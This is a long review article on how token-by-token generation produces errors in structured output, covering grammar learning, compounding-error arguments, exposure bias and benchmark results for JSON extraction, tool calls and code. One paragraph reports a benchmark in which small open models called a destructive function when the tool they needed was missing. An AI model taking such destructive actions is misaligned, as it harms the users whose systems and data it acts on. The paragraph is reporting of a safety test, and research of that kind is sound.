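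A model may need relatively little data to learn a grammar with few rules. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) finds that the number of examples a network needs grows as a power of the number of rules and the vocabulary size, although the number of possible parse trees grows exponentially with sentence length. The network's task was to identify the top symbol of a sentence, which is easier to analyze than next-token prediction. In *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026), transformers learn to predict the last token of sentences from an invented grammar. Just one of the grammar's 1,872 tree shapes produces about 10¹⁶ sentences, far more than any training set could include, so a model can succeed with a realistic amount of data only by using the grammar's hidden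 structure.

These results make it plausible that a large model learns JSON's grammar, which has few rules and appears in enormous amounts of text, but they do not guarantee that the model will apply it in every context.

### Legal steps without a correct map

A model can almost always choose a valid next token without having learned the rules. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of board positions, because columns are rarely full. Similarly, while a model writes the text inside a quoted JSON string, the allowed characters are the same whether the string belongs to a list or an object. The difference appears only after the closing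 quote, when a list needs a square bracket to close it and an object needs a curly one.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi directions in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin and a destination, followed by turns such as "north" or "east". Nearly 100% of the models' next turns were legal, and 96% to 99% of their complete routes were valid. But two routes that reach the same intersection, with the same destination, should allow the same continuations. On a test of this property, where a perfect model scores 1, the three models scored 0.05, 0.10 and 0.50.

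The researchers also tried to reconstruct the map implied by one model's routes. The reconstructed map contained streets with impossible directions and required flyovers across other streets. Correct routes with random mistakes added at the model's error rate produced a map much closer to the real one, so occasional mistakes do not explain the distortions.

The incorrect maps mattered when the model had to take detours. At each step, with a set probability, Vafa and colleagues replaced the model's turn with a random legal one that kept the destination reachable. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid.

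| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with varied street lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The model trained on random walks performed best, probably because its training data covered far more of the possible situations. Ordinary JSON files are more like the shortest paths, since people tend to reuse the same few structures.

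Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, gave chess models a harsher test. The models trained on the largest datasets chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games. Each model then played an opponent that always chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. A next-token model trained on 10 million random games eventually made an illegal move in 97% of games against this opponent. One trained on 16 million human games did so in fewer than 40% of games that began from familiar openings, but in 86% of those that began after 60 random legal moves.

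Balogh and Jelasity found that all 24 of their models made illegal moves, including those trained on the full list of legal moves at each step. They also note that next-token training on strong games cannot teach a model the difference between an illegal move and a bad one, since strong players rarely make either. The same is true of forbidden and merely unusual structures in JSON, so an odd schema could unintentionally lead a model into the kind of errors that the chess opponent provoked deliberately.

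To study what models learn in place of the full rules, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, fine-tuned models on many small artificial tasks and examined how they generalized. Models trained on the board game Othello tended to group positions by their legal next moves instead of by the complete board. This is enough to predict a legal next move, but two boards with the same legal moves now can have different legal moves later. All these experiments used models that were small by current standards and trained on a single domain, so their error rates do not transfer to present-day assistants. But the experiments show that a very high rate of valid next tokens is weak evidence that a model has learned the underlying rules.

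### Validity and breadth

Learning theorists have studied what any learner, however powerful, can learn from valid examples alone. In Mark Gold's 1967 model, an adversary chooses a language from a known and possibly infinite list, then reveals its strings one by one. The learner never sees an invalid string and gets no feedback. Gold proved that for some lists, even ones containing only regular languages, no learner is guaranteed to eventually identify the language.

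Producing valid strings is easier than identifying the language they come from. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) prove that for any countable list of infinite languages, some algorithm that sees examples from one of them eventually produces only new, valid strings. One of their examples replaces strings with sequences of evenly spaced whole numbers. Some sequences start at a lowest number and go up forever, while others continue forever in both directions. A learner that has seen 7 and 10 can safely produce 13, 16 and 19, because the true spacing must divide 3. But it cannot identify the sequence, because whenever it settles on a lowest number, the next example may be lower.

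The safe strategy may leave out many valid strings. If the true spacing is 1, the learner never produces 14 or 15. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe this as a tension between validity and breadth, the ability to produce the full range of valid strings. Their algorithm first generates too broadly and makes errors, then draws from an ever narrower part of the language.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) prove in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that a generator cannot have both full breadth and validity for any list of languages that a learner cannot identify, which includes most lists of interest. If a generator had both properties, the set of strings it could produce would match the language. A learner could then compare that set with the languages on the list and identify the right one, which Gold's result rules out. The comparison requires a way to tell whether the generator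 can produce a given string. This is always possible for a generator that works token by token, so the theorem covers language models.

Partial breadth is possible. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, measure the share of the true language that an algorithm eventually produces and show that this share can stay above zero. Their first guarantee was 1/8, according to *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026). *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) reports that 1/2 is always achievable and is the best possible guarantee, but that for some lists of languages, arbitrarily large regions of very sparse coverage are still unavoidable. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) continues the work on these gaps.

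The theory leaves out much of what matters in practice. It counts a model as failing if it gives any invalid string a probability above zero, which an unmasked softmax model always does. The impossibility theorem therefore does not distinguish a model whose output is invalid one time in ten from one whose output is invalid one time in a billion. Many of the guarantees also hold only "in the limit", without a fixed number of examples, and *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) points out that most of this work ignores how much computation is needed. Kalavasis and colleagues see the results of Allen-Zhu and Li as an encouraging sign that real models can combine good, though imperfect, validity and breadth.

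The biggest difference between the theory and a published format such as JSON is that developers already know the format's language. They can use a parser to label any string valid or invalid, and the learner in the theory has no such labels. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a learner given both valid and invalid examples can achieve validity and full breadth for every countable list of languages. But the invalid examples have to cover the errors that matter. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) shows that a checker that rejects some unwanted strings, but none in a gray zone, does not make full breadth possible for any more problems. A JSON parser has such a gray zone, because it accepts every well-formed invoice, including those with the wrong amounts.

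## How small errors add up when text is generated token by token

A small risk at each token can become a large risk for a whole file. Suppose a model has a probability e of making a fatal error at each token, and nothing can repair such an error. An output of n tokens is then valid with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.0001 and n = 2,000, about 18% of outputs are invalid (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰).

| Risk per token | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
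|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 39% | 86% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% |

The risk of an error that invalidates the file has to stay below about five in a million per token to keep the invalid share of 2,000-token files below 1%. Yet an invalid share of ε adds only −ln(1 − ε) nats per document to the training loss, which is 0.2 nats for a share of 18%.

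The computer scientist Yann LeCun made the best-known version of this argument. In his lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), he draws all possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers as a small part of it. He gives each token a probability e of leaving that part and concludes that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He repeated the argument at New York University in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

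In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". Fridman asked whether the truth in the training data might pull a model back toward correct answers. LeCun replied that fine-tuning can cover perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but that there are far too many possible prompts to cover them all. That is a reason to expect e to stay above zero, but it does not show that errors are permanent.

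### When the formula holds

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions behind the formula: the risk is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. For a strict format, a more careful definition makes only the first of them necessary. Call a token fatal if no continuation could make the output valid, and let eₜ be the probability that token t is fatal when no earlier token was. Then

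P(valid) = (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ)

The probability that an output is valid is exactly the product, over all its tokens, of one minus the risk that each token is fatal given that no earlier token was. This holds whether or not errors are independent, as long as ending the output too early also counts as a fatal token. If the risk is the same value e at each of n tokens, the product is (1 − e)ⁿ.

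The token that makes a file invalid often comes after the first mistake. If the invoice is missing the quotation mark after `paper`, the text can still become valid JSON until the model writes the bare word `amount`. Similarly, a comma after the toner line doesn't make the JSON invalid until a closing square bracket follows it. The model could avoid the error by adding a third item before the bracket, but the invoice would then charge for something nobody bought.

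In prose, a writer can always add a correction. Miranda's alternative to LeCun's formula therefore has two states, on track and off track, with a probability e of going off track and a probability r of recovering at each step. The share of outputs that are off track approaches e/(e + r) instead of 100%. With e = 0.0001 and r = 0.01, that share levels off at about 1%, however long the text. But a model that can only append tokens cannot undo a token that makes the output invalid whatever follows, so r is zero from that point on.

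The risk also varies between tokens. Almost any token is safe inside a long product description, but few are allowed after its closing quote. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, separate k key tokens, with error rate a, from the others, which have a much lower error rate b:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − a)ᵏ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

They cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context, and they suggest that k grows more slowly than n. If k stops growing and b approaches zero, longer outputs are no less reliable. They describe their account as a synthesis of other work and fit no curves. The assumption about k seems wrong for many data files, since the item list of an invoice with 200 lines has about 100 times as many brackets, quotes and commas as that of an invoice with two. Concentrating the risk in fewer tokens need not reduce it much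 either. If 180 key tokens each carry a 0.1% risk of error, the output is invalid 16% of the time, almost as often as with 2,000 tokens that each carry a 0.01% risk.

Errors may also cluster in certain documents, which lowers the share of invalid documents for the same average error rate. Suppose one document in ten uses an unfamiliar schema and has an error risk of 0.1% per token, while the rest have no risk. The average risk is still 0.01% per token, but only 8.6% of 2,000-token documents fail, compared with 18% if the risk is spread evenly.

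On other tasks, errors accumulate faster than the formula predicts. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that accuracy on repetitive exact tasks drops sharply at lengths of about 10 to 300, far below the models' input length limits, and attributes the drop to small errors that spread and amplify one another. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) traces errors on exact tasks to attention, the mechanism that selects relevant earlier tokens, which becomes imprecise when many tokens are similar. A price list with hundreds of nearly identical lines might cause the same problem.

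### Correct prefixes in training, imperfect ones in use

In next-token training, the model always predicts from the real preceding text, a practice known as teacher forcing. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) points out that even if the model strongly favors a wrong token, its next prediction is still based on the correct one. During generation, the model continues from its own output, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

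The LessWrong forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* quotes an example from chess commentary. A model writes that a queen was captured when it was not, then treats the capture as real, and its later moves stop making sense. A commenter argues that models should recover well from grammatical slips, because online text contains many slips followed by correct text, but should do worse with mistakes that people correct in private. Mistakes in data files are probably of the second kind, since people usually fix them before publishing the files.

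Evidence on the size of the effect is mixed. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compared continuations of real text with continuations of the model's own text. Continuations of the model's own text were worse, but the difference was limited and did not seem to grow during generation. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found that errors do accumulate and that perplexity, a standard measure based on the training loss, does not capture this. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) still found exposure bias in models that learn from text and images by imitating a larger model. None of these studies directly measured the share of files that would fail a parser.

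*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the accumulation to models that cannot represent the source of their data. If the class of models contains the source, the number of examples needed to match it to a given accuracy does not depend on output length, as long as the class stays equally complex. If the class does not contain the source, the trained model's error on outputs of n tokens can be about n times that of the best model in the class. Error here is the squared Hellinger distance, a bounded measure of how much two distributions over whole outputs differ. The paper also proves that no training objective that adds up a loss for each token can avoid this growth in the worst case.

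*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model has a single adjustable number, documents are n tokens long, and one document in n is of a rare kind. One setting fits all the common documents perfectly and gets only the rare ones wrong. But a rare document adds to the loss at each of its n tokens, which cancels out its rarity, so training leads to a setting that distorts the common documents. This happens even with unlimited data and no exposure bias. For a simple class of models with a two-token vocabulary, Jiang and colleagues use a different learning method to reduce the growth in error from n to √n. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method that returns a model from the same class can do better in general.

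### When training never finds the right next token

The length formula is informative only if the model predicts each token well from a correct prefix. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, show that teacher forcing can fail to produce such a model. In their task, several separate paths lead away from a central node. The prompt lists all the connections in random order and names the start and the goal, and the model must write the path between them. Only the first step involves a choice, and a solver can find the right one by tracing back from the goal.

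During training, the model is given the correct earlier nodes, so it can predict each later node by looking up a single connection. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. Once the model has learned the shortcut, it needs to find the whole path only to predict the first node. That prediction requires combining several lookups, and getting most of them right does not improve it.

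The table shows how often GPT-2 Large, an older model that they trained on up to 200,000 graphs, wrote the correct path.

| Graph | Guessing | Standard training | Training without correct prefixes | Training on the reversed path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of length 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 paths of length 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 0% | 99.9% |
| 5 paths of length 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
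| 10 paths of length 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 paths of length 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 0% | 99.9% |

Training without correct prefixes, by replacing the earlier answer tokens with identical placeholders, made the shortcut impossible. The model then solved the task on some graphs, but on others it could not fit even the training data. Reversing the path worked on every graph because each node then follows directly from the one before it.

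Two further tests support their explanation. When they gave standard models a random first node, the models followed that path almost every time on four of the five graphs, whether or not it led to the goal. When they gave a small transformer the correct first node, it completed even paths of length 40 with little loss of accuracy. The failure therefore came from the first choice, not from errors adding up. Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that no procedure applied after training can fix such a model. This seems too strong for small graphs, since if a checker could recognize the right path, a model guessing among five would need only about five tries.

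Later studies reproduced the failure but narrowed its cause. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), standard training failed again, but a model also trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens perfectly solved the graph with five paths of length five. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) used binary trees, where the shortcut does not work, and found that models trained on next-token prediction then start to learn the task. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models, and they say it is unclear whether the problem affects ordinary text.

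Some formats do require this kind of lookahead. The check digits of an IBAN come before the account number that determines them, and an invoice's total could come before its items. Putting the total last lets the model read the amounts before adding them. Digit order can also matter. In a test on three-digit addition, Bachmann and Nagarajan's model learned faster when it wrote the digits of the sum in reverse.

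### Exact tasks with improbable answers

Next-token training may also affect tasks that have only one right answer. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that models would be more accurate when the right answer was probable as text, even on tasks that involved no chance. Their tests confirmed this. For example, models were better at reversing a list of words when the reversed list was likely as text.

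The same researchers then tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason through a problem before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that it did much better than earlier models on many tasks but was still sensitive to how probable the answer was. In shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable. When forming acronyms, it scored 99.9% using the second letters of words and 100% using the first, but it used far more tokens for the second letters.

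Newer models probably score higher on these tests, but the results suggest a particular risk for account numbers and supplier codes, which are improbable strings by design. A model that has to copy `S-1042` might write `S-1024` if that code is much more common in its training data. The file would pass a schema check and, if `S-1024` is also a real code, a registry check.

### How sampling settings change the invalid share

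Changing the sampling temperature can greatly change the share of outputs that are invalid, even if the model stays the same. Suppose that at each of 2,000 steps the model chooses between one valid token and one that makes the whole output invalid, which has a probability of 0.0001 at temperature 1.

| Temperature | Risk per token | Invalid share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.000001% | 0.002% |
| 0.7 | 0.0002% | 0.4% |
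| 1.0 | 0.01% | 18% |
| 1.2 | 0.05% | 60% |
| 1.5 | 0.2% | 99% |

Truncated sampling removes improbable tokens before one is drawn. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. After `{"amount": 40` in the earlier example, top-p sampling with p = 0.95 keeps the brace and the comma, which together have a probability of 0.999, and removes the invalid parenthesis.

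Settings such as greedy decoding use only the model's probabilities, while masking in constrained decoding also uses the grammar. These settings prevent errors from unlikely tokens, but can make errors more frequent where the wrong token is the most likely one. Suppose one document in 50 contains a step at which the model gives a probability of 0.6 to a token that makes the document invalid. Sampling at temperature 1 fails at that step in 1.2% of all documents, but greedy decoding fails in 2%.

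### Drafting before the final answer

A reasoning model writes working text before its final answer, and software can keep that text out of the file. A mistake in the working text therefore need not make the file invalid, and the model has a chance to correct it. A commenter on *Contra LeCun*, whom Arbuzov and colleagues identify as the writer Gwern, considers LeCun's argument refuted because a model can write a wrong answer, notice the mistake and correct it, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer.

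Drafting also helps with lookahead. A model can first add up the amounts, divide the account number by 97 or trace a path back from its goal, and then copy the result into the answer. This makes a difficult key token much easier to predict. But the model still writes the final file one token at a time, and a misplaced bracket still makes that file invalid.

Revision also depends on the model detecting its mistakes. In the discussion of *Contra LeCun*, a commenter prompted GPT-4 to analyze a chess position, suggest three legal moves, choose one and then check that it was legal. Late in the game, all three suggestions were illegal, but its check marked the chosen move as legal.

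## Measured errors in JSON, tool calls and data extraction

Strong models now almost always write valid JSON when the output is short, but many of the values in it can still be wrong. They produce valid output less reliably when it is very long or in a less common format. Benchmarks with reference answers can measure both validity and correctness.

### Valid objects with wrong values

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) tested how well 21 models extract data from text. Each of the 5,324 records has a source text, a question, a JSON schema and a checked answer. The sources are 5,000 sets of Wikipedia passages, 209 PDF pages converted to text by optical character recognition (OCR), and 115 meeting transcripts. The models received only text, so the results do not depend on how well they process images or sound.

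The table shows how often five of the models satisfied the schema ("valid") and what share of their values matched the reference answer exactly ("exact"). Both averages give more weight to records with complex schemas.

| Model | Wikipedia: valid | exact | OCR: valid | exact | Meetings: valid | exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 84.9% | 57.5% | 90.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.97% | 82.5% | 92.0% | 54.6% | 86.9% | 18.0% |
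| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.3% | 82.2% | 78.6% | 55.9% | 86.0% | 23.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.4% | 80.9% | 88.7% | 46.6% | 95.6% | 20.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 79.8% | 99.5% | 67.2% | 77.3% | 17.8% |

The highest exact scores by any model were 83.0% on Wikipedia passages, 67.2% on OCR text and 23.7% on meetings. GPT-5.4 satisfied the schema 99.3% of the time across all sources, but only 46.9% of its objects were entirely correct, excluding meetings. On meetings, no model got more than 0.9% of objects entirely correct. Errors add up across values as they do across tokens. If an object has four values and each independently has an 82.5% chance of being correct, the whole object has only a 46% chance.

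The scoring makes the gap look larger than it is. A model that writes "First of December" where the reference has "December 1st" gets no credit. One of the benchmark's sample schemas requires a free-text field named `reasoning`, which two careful people would rarely word the same way. List items must also appear in the reference order, so a model that omits the first item can lose credit for all the others. On the Wikipedia records, a mismatch in structure can make every value count as wrong, as happens when the reference has five values and the model adds a sixth to a list.

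Singh and colleagues also switched off reasoning where they could. Many of the questions require combining facts from two passages, so the models might have scored higher with reasoning. The meeting results are probably the least informative, because the questions are about things like "key technical decisions", which people can describe in many ways. Partial credit for shared words raises Gemini 2.5 Flash's score there from 23.7% to 46.4%.

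But some errors are real. One model wrote "25 to 35" when the meeting transcript gave a product's target market as "15 to 35 years". Singh and colleagues give examples of both real errors and harmless rewording but do not count either, so the true rate of wrong values is unknown. They work for JigsawStack, whose own extraction model, Interfaze-Beta, came sixth overall.

The main tests put the schema in the prompt and did not use constrained decoding. In a smaller test on the meeting transcripts, Singh and colleagues also had the providers enforce the schema for three models. The share of valid outputs rose by almost 10 percentage points for two Gemini models but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4. They do not explain the drop, but their limit of 2,048 output tokens may have cut some answers short. The share of exact values changed by −0.7 to +3.3 points, so enforcement left most of the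 wrong values in place.

### Broken syntax

*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), which tests models on laboratory procedures, reports recent formatting error rates for short answers. In 1,490 attempts each, Claude Opus 5, three GPT-5.6 models and Gemini 3.6 Flash never gave a misformatted answer, although the Gemini model refused to answer 106 times. The error rate was 0.7% for Grok 4.5, 4.2% for Kimi K3 and 12.1% for GLM 5.2. A model with no errors in 1,490 attempts could still have a true error rate of up to about 0.2%, or 200 failures in 100,000 files. These tests predate the models released in the autumn of 2026.

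Long outputs are much harder. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on filling in JSON schemas from 35 PDFs. Only 4.6% of the fields passed, but every field of an invalid output counted as failed, whether or not the model had read it correctly, and only 107 of the 210 outputs were valid. One schema for company financial reports, with 369 fields, accounts for 84% of the field scores, and no model produced a valid output for it. Without that schema, the pass rate is 28.0%. Within valid outputs it is 72.9%, though these come mostly from the easier documents.

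The 103 failures had several causes:

| Cause | Outputs |
|---|---|
| Empty response | 41 |
| Comma before a closing brace | 31 |
| PDF longer than Claude's 100-page limit | 20 |
| JSON cut off before the end | 9 |
| Input too long for the model | 2 |

The extra commas, like the one in the invoice example, are the clearest case of plausible but invalid output. Only the Claude and Gemini models wrote them, and 20 of the 31 cases were in the financial reports. The page limit, by contrast, is not evidence of how well a model writes JSON.

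Output length affected validity more than nesting did. Loan contracts require only about 900 tokens of JSON, and the four models that could open these files produced valid output every time. Research papers have a schema of 16 fields, but their long lists of citations bring the output to about 25,000 tokens, and only 39% of outputs were valid. Sports results have the deepest nesting, at six levels, but need only about 3,400 tokens, and 90% of outputs were valid. This fits the length formula, by which even a 0.01% risk per token would make 92% of 25,000-token outputs invalid.

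When Ferguson and colleagues repeated the experiment with the providers' schema enforcement turned on, the share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37%, partly because all three providers rejected the résumé schema as unsupported. Without enforcement, the models had produced valid output for that schema in 26 of 42 attempts.

Models also have trouble with less common formats. *StructEval* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models of the GPT-4o generation on 18 formats. Most scored above 90% when writing JSON, YAML, CSV, HTML or Markdown. All 12 struggled with TOML (a format for configuration files), SVG (drawings), Mermaid (diagrams) and Vega (charts).

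The open models averaged only 8.6 out of 100 points on TOML. Valid syntax accounts for 20 of those points and the required content for the other 80, so at most 43% of their TOML files can have parsed. TOML's rules are arguably simpler than YAML's, which suggests that the models were trained on too few TOML examples. Current models probably do better, but they could do similarly badly on a company's private format.

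### Missing fields and wrong types

Larger models rarely leave out required fields when the schema is small. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested 22 open models on 995 short messages, such as sick-leave requests and support tickets. GPT-4o wrote the messages from JSON objects, and the models had to recover those objects. The table covers DeepSeek-R1 models of different sizes that received the schema in the prompt. An output can contain more than one kind of error.

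| Model size (parameters) | Outputs with an error, of 995 | Of these, missing a field | Of these, with a wrong value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 790 | 36.8% | 76.7% |
| 7 billion | 601 | 1.2% | 91.5% |
| 14 billion | 561 | 0.2% | 96.4% |
| 70 billion | 538 | 0.2% | 97.8% |

Missing fields almost disappear at 7 billion parameters, but even the largest model makes at least one error in more than half of its outputs. Many of these errors are probably harmless, since the support tickets include a free-text description and any difference in wording counts as a wrong value. GPT-4o, tested for comparison, scored 96% on individual fields and values, with partial credit for similar text, but got only about half of the objects exactly right.

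Tenckhoff and colleagues also had the software enforce the schema. Across all models, complete failures fell from 1,597 to 18, and missing fields or values from 2,879 to 1,169. Wrong values and extra fields rose from 14,171 to 20,652. Part of this rise comes from how errors are counted, because an output that fails to parse has no values to mark as wrong. But the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model also produced fewer perfect objects with enforcement (364) than without it (433).

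Wrong types, such as the string `"42"` instead of the number 42, are also rare in strong models. On Singh and colleagues' Wikipedia records, GPT-5.4 used the right type for 99.97% of its values, while the weakest model, GPT-OSS 20B, did so for 85.8%.

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2026) tested one model on five business tasks in six software setups, using the same schemas and similar prompts. With the PydanticAI, LangGraph and DSPy libraries, nearly all outputs were valid and the average quality score was between 0.91 and 0.94. The other three setups did much worse, lowering the overall share of valid outputs to 68.4%. A low validity rate in a benchmark may therefore reflect the software that passes the schema to the model and reads the reply.

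### Impossible values

Some values satisfy a schema but cannot be right. The schema for support tickets in *LLMStructBench* requires dates to have two digits, two digits and four digits, separated by dots, so it accepts `45.13.2023`, which is not a valid date. A program could catch this error without the source message, as it can catch an invoice total that does not match the items or an IBAN with the wrong check digits.

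None of these benchmarks reports how often models write impossible values. Exact matching counts them together with all other wrong values, so the errors behind a score of 80% could include many that a simple formula would catch, or almost none. *Just A Rather Very Intelligent Spoken Agent* (2026), which tests models on multi-step tasks with tools, found that GPT-5.5 tended to finish plausible work before checking exact identifiers. This gives some indication of how errors in account numbers and product codes arise.

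### Missing records and wrong tool calls

A schema usually does not specify how many entries a list should have, so an extraction that stops after 50 of 1,000 rows can still be valid. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the other benchmark of that name, found such omissions to be the main problem in long documents. Its score falls when values are wrong, missing or superfluous. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages but 27.9% on those of more than 50 pages, mostly because it left out whole records. On tables with over 1,000 rows it scored 1.5%, even with schema enforcement.

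Claude Code with Opus 4.8, an agent that can write and run programs to read a file, fell only slightly, from 90.1% on short documents to 88.1% on long ones. Zhang and colleagues work for LlamaIndex, whose product ranked first, but the difference between a single model reply and an agent does not depend on that ranking.

Tool calls have similar problems. A tool call, or function call, is a small structured object that names a function for other software to run and gives its arguments. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 309 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. The models could write the calls in JSON or as a Python script. An answer counted as correct only if every call matched the reference, apart from differences in punctuation and capitalization.

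| Model | Correct with JSON | Correct with Python |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 81.9% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.2% | 82.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 87.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5% | 86.1% |

Each figure has a margin of error of 4 to 6 points. JSON scores did not improve from older to newer models, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 10 points below GPT-4o. GPT-5.6 Sol probably interpreted most of the tasks correctly, because it solved far more of them in Python. GPT-4o scored low in Python because of a syntax error. In longer scripts it wrote the characters `\n` instead of real line breaks, so the scripts did not run. The GPT-5.6 models did not make this error.

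When a task required up to about 70 calls at once, Claude Sonnet 5 made all of them, but it omitted some when a task required more. Long lists lead to similar omissions.

A call can also be wrong even when its arguments are perfect, because the task needed a different function or none. *PluginEval* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes 500 requests, out of 3,000, for which the model should not call a particular tool, or any tool.

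In *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026), some small open models called a destructive function when the one a task needed was missing. IBM's Granite solved 1% of these tasks and made 118 harmful calls, while the commercial models were among the more careful. A schema validator would have accepted a harmful call if the function existed and its arguments had the right types.

### Why wrong values go unnoticed

A parser reports a broken file immediately, so the receiving program can stop or request a new one, but a wrong value in a valid file can pass unnoticed. If a model writes 58.00 instead of 85.00 for the toner on an invoice, the payment program can transfer the wrong amount. Comparing the total with the sum of the items helps only if the model copied the total from the invoice. If the model added up its own amounts, the total and the sum will match despite the error.

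A valid object can also give a reader fewer clues to a possible error than prose would. Prose can include a note that a figure was hard to read, but a number field can hold only a number. In some of their schemas, Shapiro and colleagues include fields for confidence and for requesting human review. The model fills in those fields too, so they help only if it can detect its own uncertainty.

Error logs can overstate accuracy when they count only invalid output. Suppose a model extracts data from 10,000 invoices into one file each, and 10 files are invalid while another 200 are valid but have a wrong amount. The log shows 10 failures and a success rate of 99.9%, but only 97.9% of the files are correct. If a better model or schema enforcement removes the 10 invalid files, the log will show no failures, but 200 wrong amounts will still reach the payment system.

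Extracted values are easier to check against the source if the system shows where each one came from. The general models and coding agents that Zhang and colleagues tested did not show this by default. The best specialized service scored 84.9% for giving a correct value with the right page, but 46.4% for also marking the exact place on the page.

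## Measured errors in programs and formal specifications

A program has to pass a series of checks. A parser checks its punctuation and structure. In languages with type rules, a compiler then checks that every name refers to something and that every operation gets the right kind of value. A package manager looks up the outside libraries the program needs, and tests run it on sample inputs. Finally, someone has to judge whether the program does what the user wanted.

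The best models are now very good at ordinary programming, and many of the error rates below come from weaker ones. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists scores of 74% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude 4.5 Opus, both from late 2025, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source projects. The leading models of late 2026 are stronger and can often finish software work that would take a skilled programmer a day.

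### Type errors and syntax errors

In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) tested six open models on TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type rules. The models wrote, translated and repaired short programs from two standard collections, HumanEval and MBPP. On average, 94% of the compile errors were type errors and 6% were syntax errors. The table shows the results for writing new HumanEval programs.

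| Model (parameters) | Programs that did not compile | Of these, because of syntax | Share that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 103 | 11 | 29.1% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 45 | 4 | 56.6% |
| Gemma 2 (27 billion) | 15 | 2 | 69.5% |
| CodeLlama (34 billion) | 86 | 15 | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek Coder (33 billion) | 26 | 1 | 68.9% |
| Qwen2.5 (32 billion) | 17 | 0 | 79.6% |

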